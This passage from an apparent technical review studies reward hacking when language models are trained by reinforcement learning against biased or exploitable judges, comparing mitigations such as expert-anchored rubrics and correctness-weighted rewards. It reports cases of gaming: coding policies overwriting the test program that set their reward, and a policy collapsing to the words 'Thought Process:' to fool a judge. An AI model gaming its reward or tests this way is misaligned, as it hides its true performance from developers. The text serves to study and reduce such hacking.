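Fine-tuning on good demonstrations before reinforcement learning can reduce how often the model produces a feature that the judge favours. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, a small bonus multiplied a neutral feature's odds by 12.2, which took it from 5% of responses to 39%. If fine-tuning first cuts the feature to 0.5%, and the fine-tuned model serves as the reference, the same bonus takes it only to 6%. The bonus still multiplies the odds by 12.2, however, and a bonus twice as large would take the feature from 0.5% to 43%. Without a penalty, a rare feature still spreads but takes longer.

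A developer can also keep training on the demonstrations during reinforcement learning, by maximising

average reward + λ · average log π(demonstration),

where λ sets the weight of the demonstrations. Suppose that none of them has the feature and that the policy uses it in a share f of its responses. The bonus then adds b·f, and the demonstrations can have at most the remaining 1 − f of the probability. The part of the objective that depends on f is

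b·f + λ · log(1 − f),

which is largest at f = 1 − λ/b, or at zero if λ is at least as large as b. With a bonus of 0.05, a λ of 0.02 leaves the feature in 60% of responses and a λ of 0.05 removes it. This describes an ideal policy on a prompt that has demonstrations. On other prompts, the protection depends on how well the policy generalises, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make the bonus much larger than 0.05.

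Both calculations assume that the demonstrations lack the favoured feature. If a fifth of the reference model's responses have the feature because the demonstrations did, multiplying the odds by 12.2 raises that share to 75%. Starting from a model trained on demonstrations can therefore make the favoured feature easier to amplify.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models did pick up cheating from demonstrations. The models wrote code and could cheat by overwriting the test program that determined their reward. Researchers first fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, of which only 1.2% contained such cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without this fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance levelled off. The share of models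 that cheated was similar in both groups, so there is stronger evidence that the fine-tuning made the damage worse than that it made cheating more common. Selecting the demonstrations by true reward instead of by the exploitable tests removed the inherited cheating.

That experiment varied the supervised stage, but a test program supplied the reward. No experiment described so far varies the demonstrations, or the weight of a demonstration loss, while keeping a biased or noisy judge fixed. The closest is Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic study, in which an instruction-tuned model that never wrote the favoured programming word did not acquire the bias. This is consistent with the idea that a different starting point can protect a policy, but the models also differed in other ways. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model, each on its own set of demonstrations, with the sets differing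 only in a known feature, then train both copies with a judge that gives a bonus for that feature.

### Reference answers for the judge

When a judge grades an answer about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient needs, it may reward a confident tone if it can't work out the correct dose. If it is given an expert's answer, it only has to check whether the two answers give the same dose. The reference helps less with matters it doesn't settle, such as whether a longer explanation is better.

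In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, policies trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them. The reference answers probably helped the rubrics include the right criteria. The comparison doesn't show that the judge became less biased in applying them.

Turning a reference answer into grading criteria may work at least as well as showing the answer to the judge. In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, rubric rewards matched or beat rewards that used expert-written answers directly.

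A judge with a reference answer can still be exploited. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock reasoning openers, which contain no answer, raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. When a policy trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

It also matters whether the policy can see the reference material. In Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues' *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, the judge scores criteria using source material that the policy never sees, so the policy can't copy it. The policies Nagori trained saw the documents and copied them. A common automatic measure of faithfulness to the documents failed to return a score for 28% to 41% of answers from the policies that copied most, compared with 4% to 7% for the untrained models. An average over the scored answers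 would therefore leave out many of the copied ones.

Reference answers can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an 11% error rate for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming test. A rubric writer that relies on a wrong solution turns the mistake into a criterion, and a more accurate judge will apply that criterion more consistently.

Some methods use the reference without a judge, rewarding the policy according to the probability it gives to the reference answer after its own reasoning. In one comparison with human labels, a score of this kind ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model that checked answers and 61% for a rule-based checker. Removing the judge removes its biases, but correct answers worded differently from the reference get too little credit.

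Testing a solution with a program, where possible, seems safer than asking a judge to compare it with a reference answer. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built conversational coding tasks and kept those that a weak model usually failed and a strong one usually solved. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained on the chosen tasks averaged 34.0 on three benchmarks when a program tested the trial solutions, compared with 25.0 when a judge checked them against the known answers. On one benchmark, the policy trained on tasks chosen with the judge's help scored 28.0, below the untrained model's 36.8. The judge helped select tasks but did not supply the reward, so this is only indirect evidence about biased rewards.

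### Rubrics anchored to expert writing

Writing has no reference answer for a judge to match, but there are plenty of examples of good writing. Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used these to correct the criteria. Meta presented this work in a research blog in September 2026, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), and published the full paper in October.

In one study, researchers removed one section from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, acting as judges, preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a rubric from GPT-5.6, the model's section always scored higher. The study assumes that the expert's version is better, which won't always be true. If it usually is, a developer who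 let these judges choose the demonstrations would mostly discard the expert writing, and fine-tuning would teach the model the judges' preferences before reinforcement learning began.

The remedy is RL-XAR (Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics). One model writes a rubric for each paper from a general instruction. A second model is given the margins by which expert sections outscore model-written ones, including the cases where they don't, and revises the instruction to widen the gap. Over seven rounds on eight papers, the average gap on five held-out papers rose from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76. The first rubrics listed the paper's contents, which favoured sections that tried to summarise the whole paper. The revised rubrics rewarded keeping to the section's purpose and leaving things out.

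Showing the rubric writer the expert's own section widened the gap on held-out papers further, from 1.79 to 2.49 with GPT-5.6 as the judge. Part of that increase arises because criteria drawn from a text favour that text. There is some evidence that rubrics written without seeing the expert's section measure quality, not just human authorship. The experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 for papers judged well written, but only 0.37 for those judged poorly written.

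Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO under a much larger Qwen judge. GPT-5.6 scored the results on a scale where an expert's section gets 10, using three sets of rubrics, each made to expose the policy's faults at that stage.

| Policy | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
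| Trained on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After one round, the policy beat the experts on the criteria it had trained on but got much worse on the next set. Anchoring a rubric to expert writing evidently did not stop the policy from over-optimising it. A second round fixed this, and the score also rose on the third set of rubrics, which were not used in training.

In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained policy to the untrained one 16 times out of 18 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times out of 20 on stories. These are small tests by people who developed the method. With only the untrained policy as a baseline, they also can't separate the effect of the expert anchor from that of rubric training in general.

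The method helped much less with Wikipedia articles, where the score rose from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. Li and colleagues partly blame the training judge. Even with the revised rubrics, the smaller Qwen3.5-27B rated model-written stories and articles above the experts', so better criteria don't help much if the judge can't tell whether a text meets them.

### Correctness plus a fifth of the judge's score

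Suppose a developer trains on

reward = x + 0.2 · s,

where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the judge's score between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.2. However biased the judge is, it cannot rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

A biased judge can still favor some correct answers over others that are equally correct. In the table, the judge gives long answers 0.9 and short ones 0.5, although length makes no difference to their quality. One group of eight contains two answers for each combination of length (long or short) and correctness (correct or incorrect). The other contains four long and four short answers, all correct.

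| Answer | Judge score | Reward | GRPO advantage, half the group correct | GRPO advantage, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 0.9 | 1.18 | +1.08 | +1.00 |
| Correct, short | 0.5 | 1.10 | +0.92 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, long | 0.9 | 0.18 | −0.92 | – |
| Wrong, short | 0.5 | 0.10 | −1.08 | – |

In the first group, length is worth 0.16 to a correct answer. In the second, x is the same for every answer and drops out, so length is worth 2.00, as much as if the judge's score were the whole reward. Reducing the judge's weight from 0.2 to 0.02 would cut the 0.16 to 0.016 but leave the 2.00 unchanged. The same happens in a group where every answer is wrong.

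Groups in which every answer is correct become more common as training succeeds. If the policy answers a prompt correctly half the time, they make up less than 1% of groups of eight. At 90% accuracy the share is 43%, and at 98% it is 85%. The checkable reward therefore protects least once the policy answers nearly every prompt correctly. Dropping the division by the standard deviation helps, because length is then worth 0.08 in both groups, compared with about 1 for correctness.

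The guarantee also covers only finished answers, not habits. A habit that raises the judge's score by 0.4 adds 0.08 to the reward, so it can raise the average reward even if it lowers accuracy by up to eight percentage points. The fix from *Multi-Reward Hacking*, which gives the extra credit only to correct answers, limits this somewhat and stops the judge's score from affecting how wrong answers rank against each other. It has no effect on groups in which every answer is correct.

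All of this depends on the program accepting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science. A correct answer that the program rejects can earn at most 0.2, and the judge then ranks it against wrong answers.

### Mixed rewards in training

In TraceLift, the method from *Correct Is Not Enough*, the policy writes plans for a fixed second model. The reward gives equal weight to the test result and the plan's quality score, which comes from a trained reward model. The table shows average results for Qwen2.5-7B on four programming benchmarks.

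| Reward for the plan | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 50.49% |
| Test result | 52.28% |
| Test result + quality | 51.55% |
| Quality × usefulness | 52.69% |
| Test result + quality × usefulness | 54.89% |

Usefulness is again the plan's effect on the second model's success rate. Adding the quality score to the test result gave a slightly worse policy than using the test result alone, and on HumanEval this policy solved 65.9% of problems, fewer than the untrained model's 68.9%. When the quality score is instead multiplied by usefulness, it adds nothing to the reward if the plan doesn't help the second model, and a high score reduces the reward if the plan lowers that model's success rate.

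The full method also beat training on test results alone for two other models in programming, by 2.0 and 2.4 points, and for all three models in mathematics, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. The 0.7-point loss from adding the plain score could be due to chance, since measuring usefulness with one or five trial runs instead of three lowered the average by 1.1 or 1.7 points. The quality score did not reward length in any obvious way. TraceLift's plans averaged 136 tokens near the end of training, compared with 166 for the policy trained on test results. The experiment shows how to make a quality score more useful, but it doesn't measure tolerance to a biased one, because nobody added a known bias to the score.

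A medical experiment in *EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to adding a judge score to a correctness reward. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite rated the reasoning behind each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and the researchers added the rescaled rating to a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis. After 50 training steps, their method did better than GRPO with resampled training data on 10 of 11 measures of accuracy and fairness. The largest accuracy gap between demographic groups was 8.6 points with their method and 9.0 with GRPO. Both policies trained with the judge, so the comparison does not show whether the correctness reward limited the judge's bias.

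EQPO could even make a judge's bias matter more. It divides each advantage by a factor that includes the patient group's average reward, so that groups with low rewards get larger updates. Suppose two patient groups of equal size both average 0.5, and the judge then adds 0.25 to every response about one group. GRPO would cancel this error, but EQPO would shrink that group's updates by a third relative to the other's.

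Another way to combine the two signals is to use the judge only when the checkable reward cannot distinguish between the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that a small policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% when its reward came from a model that scores reasoning steps. Using those scores only in groups where every answer had failed avoided this reward hacking. One likely reason is that such groups become rarer as the policy improves, whereas a score added to every answer gains influence as more groups become entirely correct.

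Known answers may also help when a developer has only a few. In a study of policies rewarded for agreeing with their own most common answer, known answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not if they chose them at random. It is uncertain whether this result applies to judges, because a judge's errors differ from a policy's errors about itself.

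Correctness checks cannot limit the influence of a judge's taste in style, but a program can measure some aspects of style directly. In a small study, Li and colleagues multiplied the judge's reward for stories by a score for how closely features such as sentence length and punctuation matched those in the expert's text.

| Feature | Expert | Untrained policy | Judge reward only | Judge reward × style score |
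|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Questions and exclamations per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the judge's score alone doubled sentence length and made sentences much longer than the expert's. Adding the style score reversed most of that increase without lowering the rubric score, so the judge had been rating two quite different styles equally. However, the style score restrains only the features that the developer thought to measure, and a policy can match an author's punctuation but still write badly.
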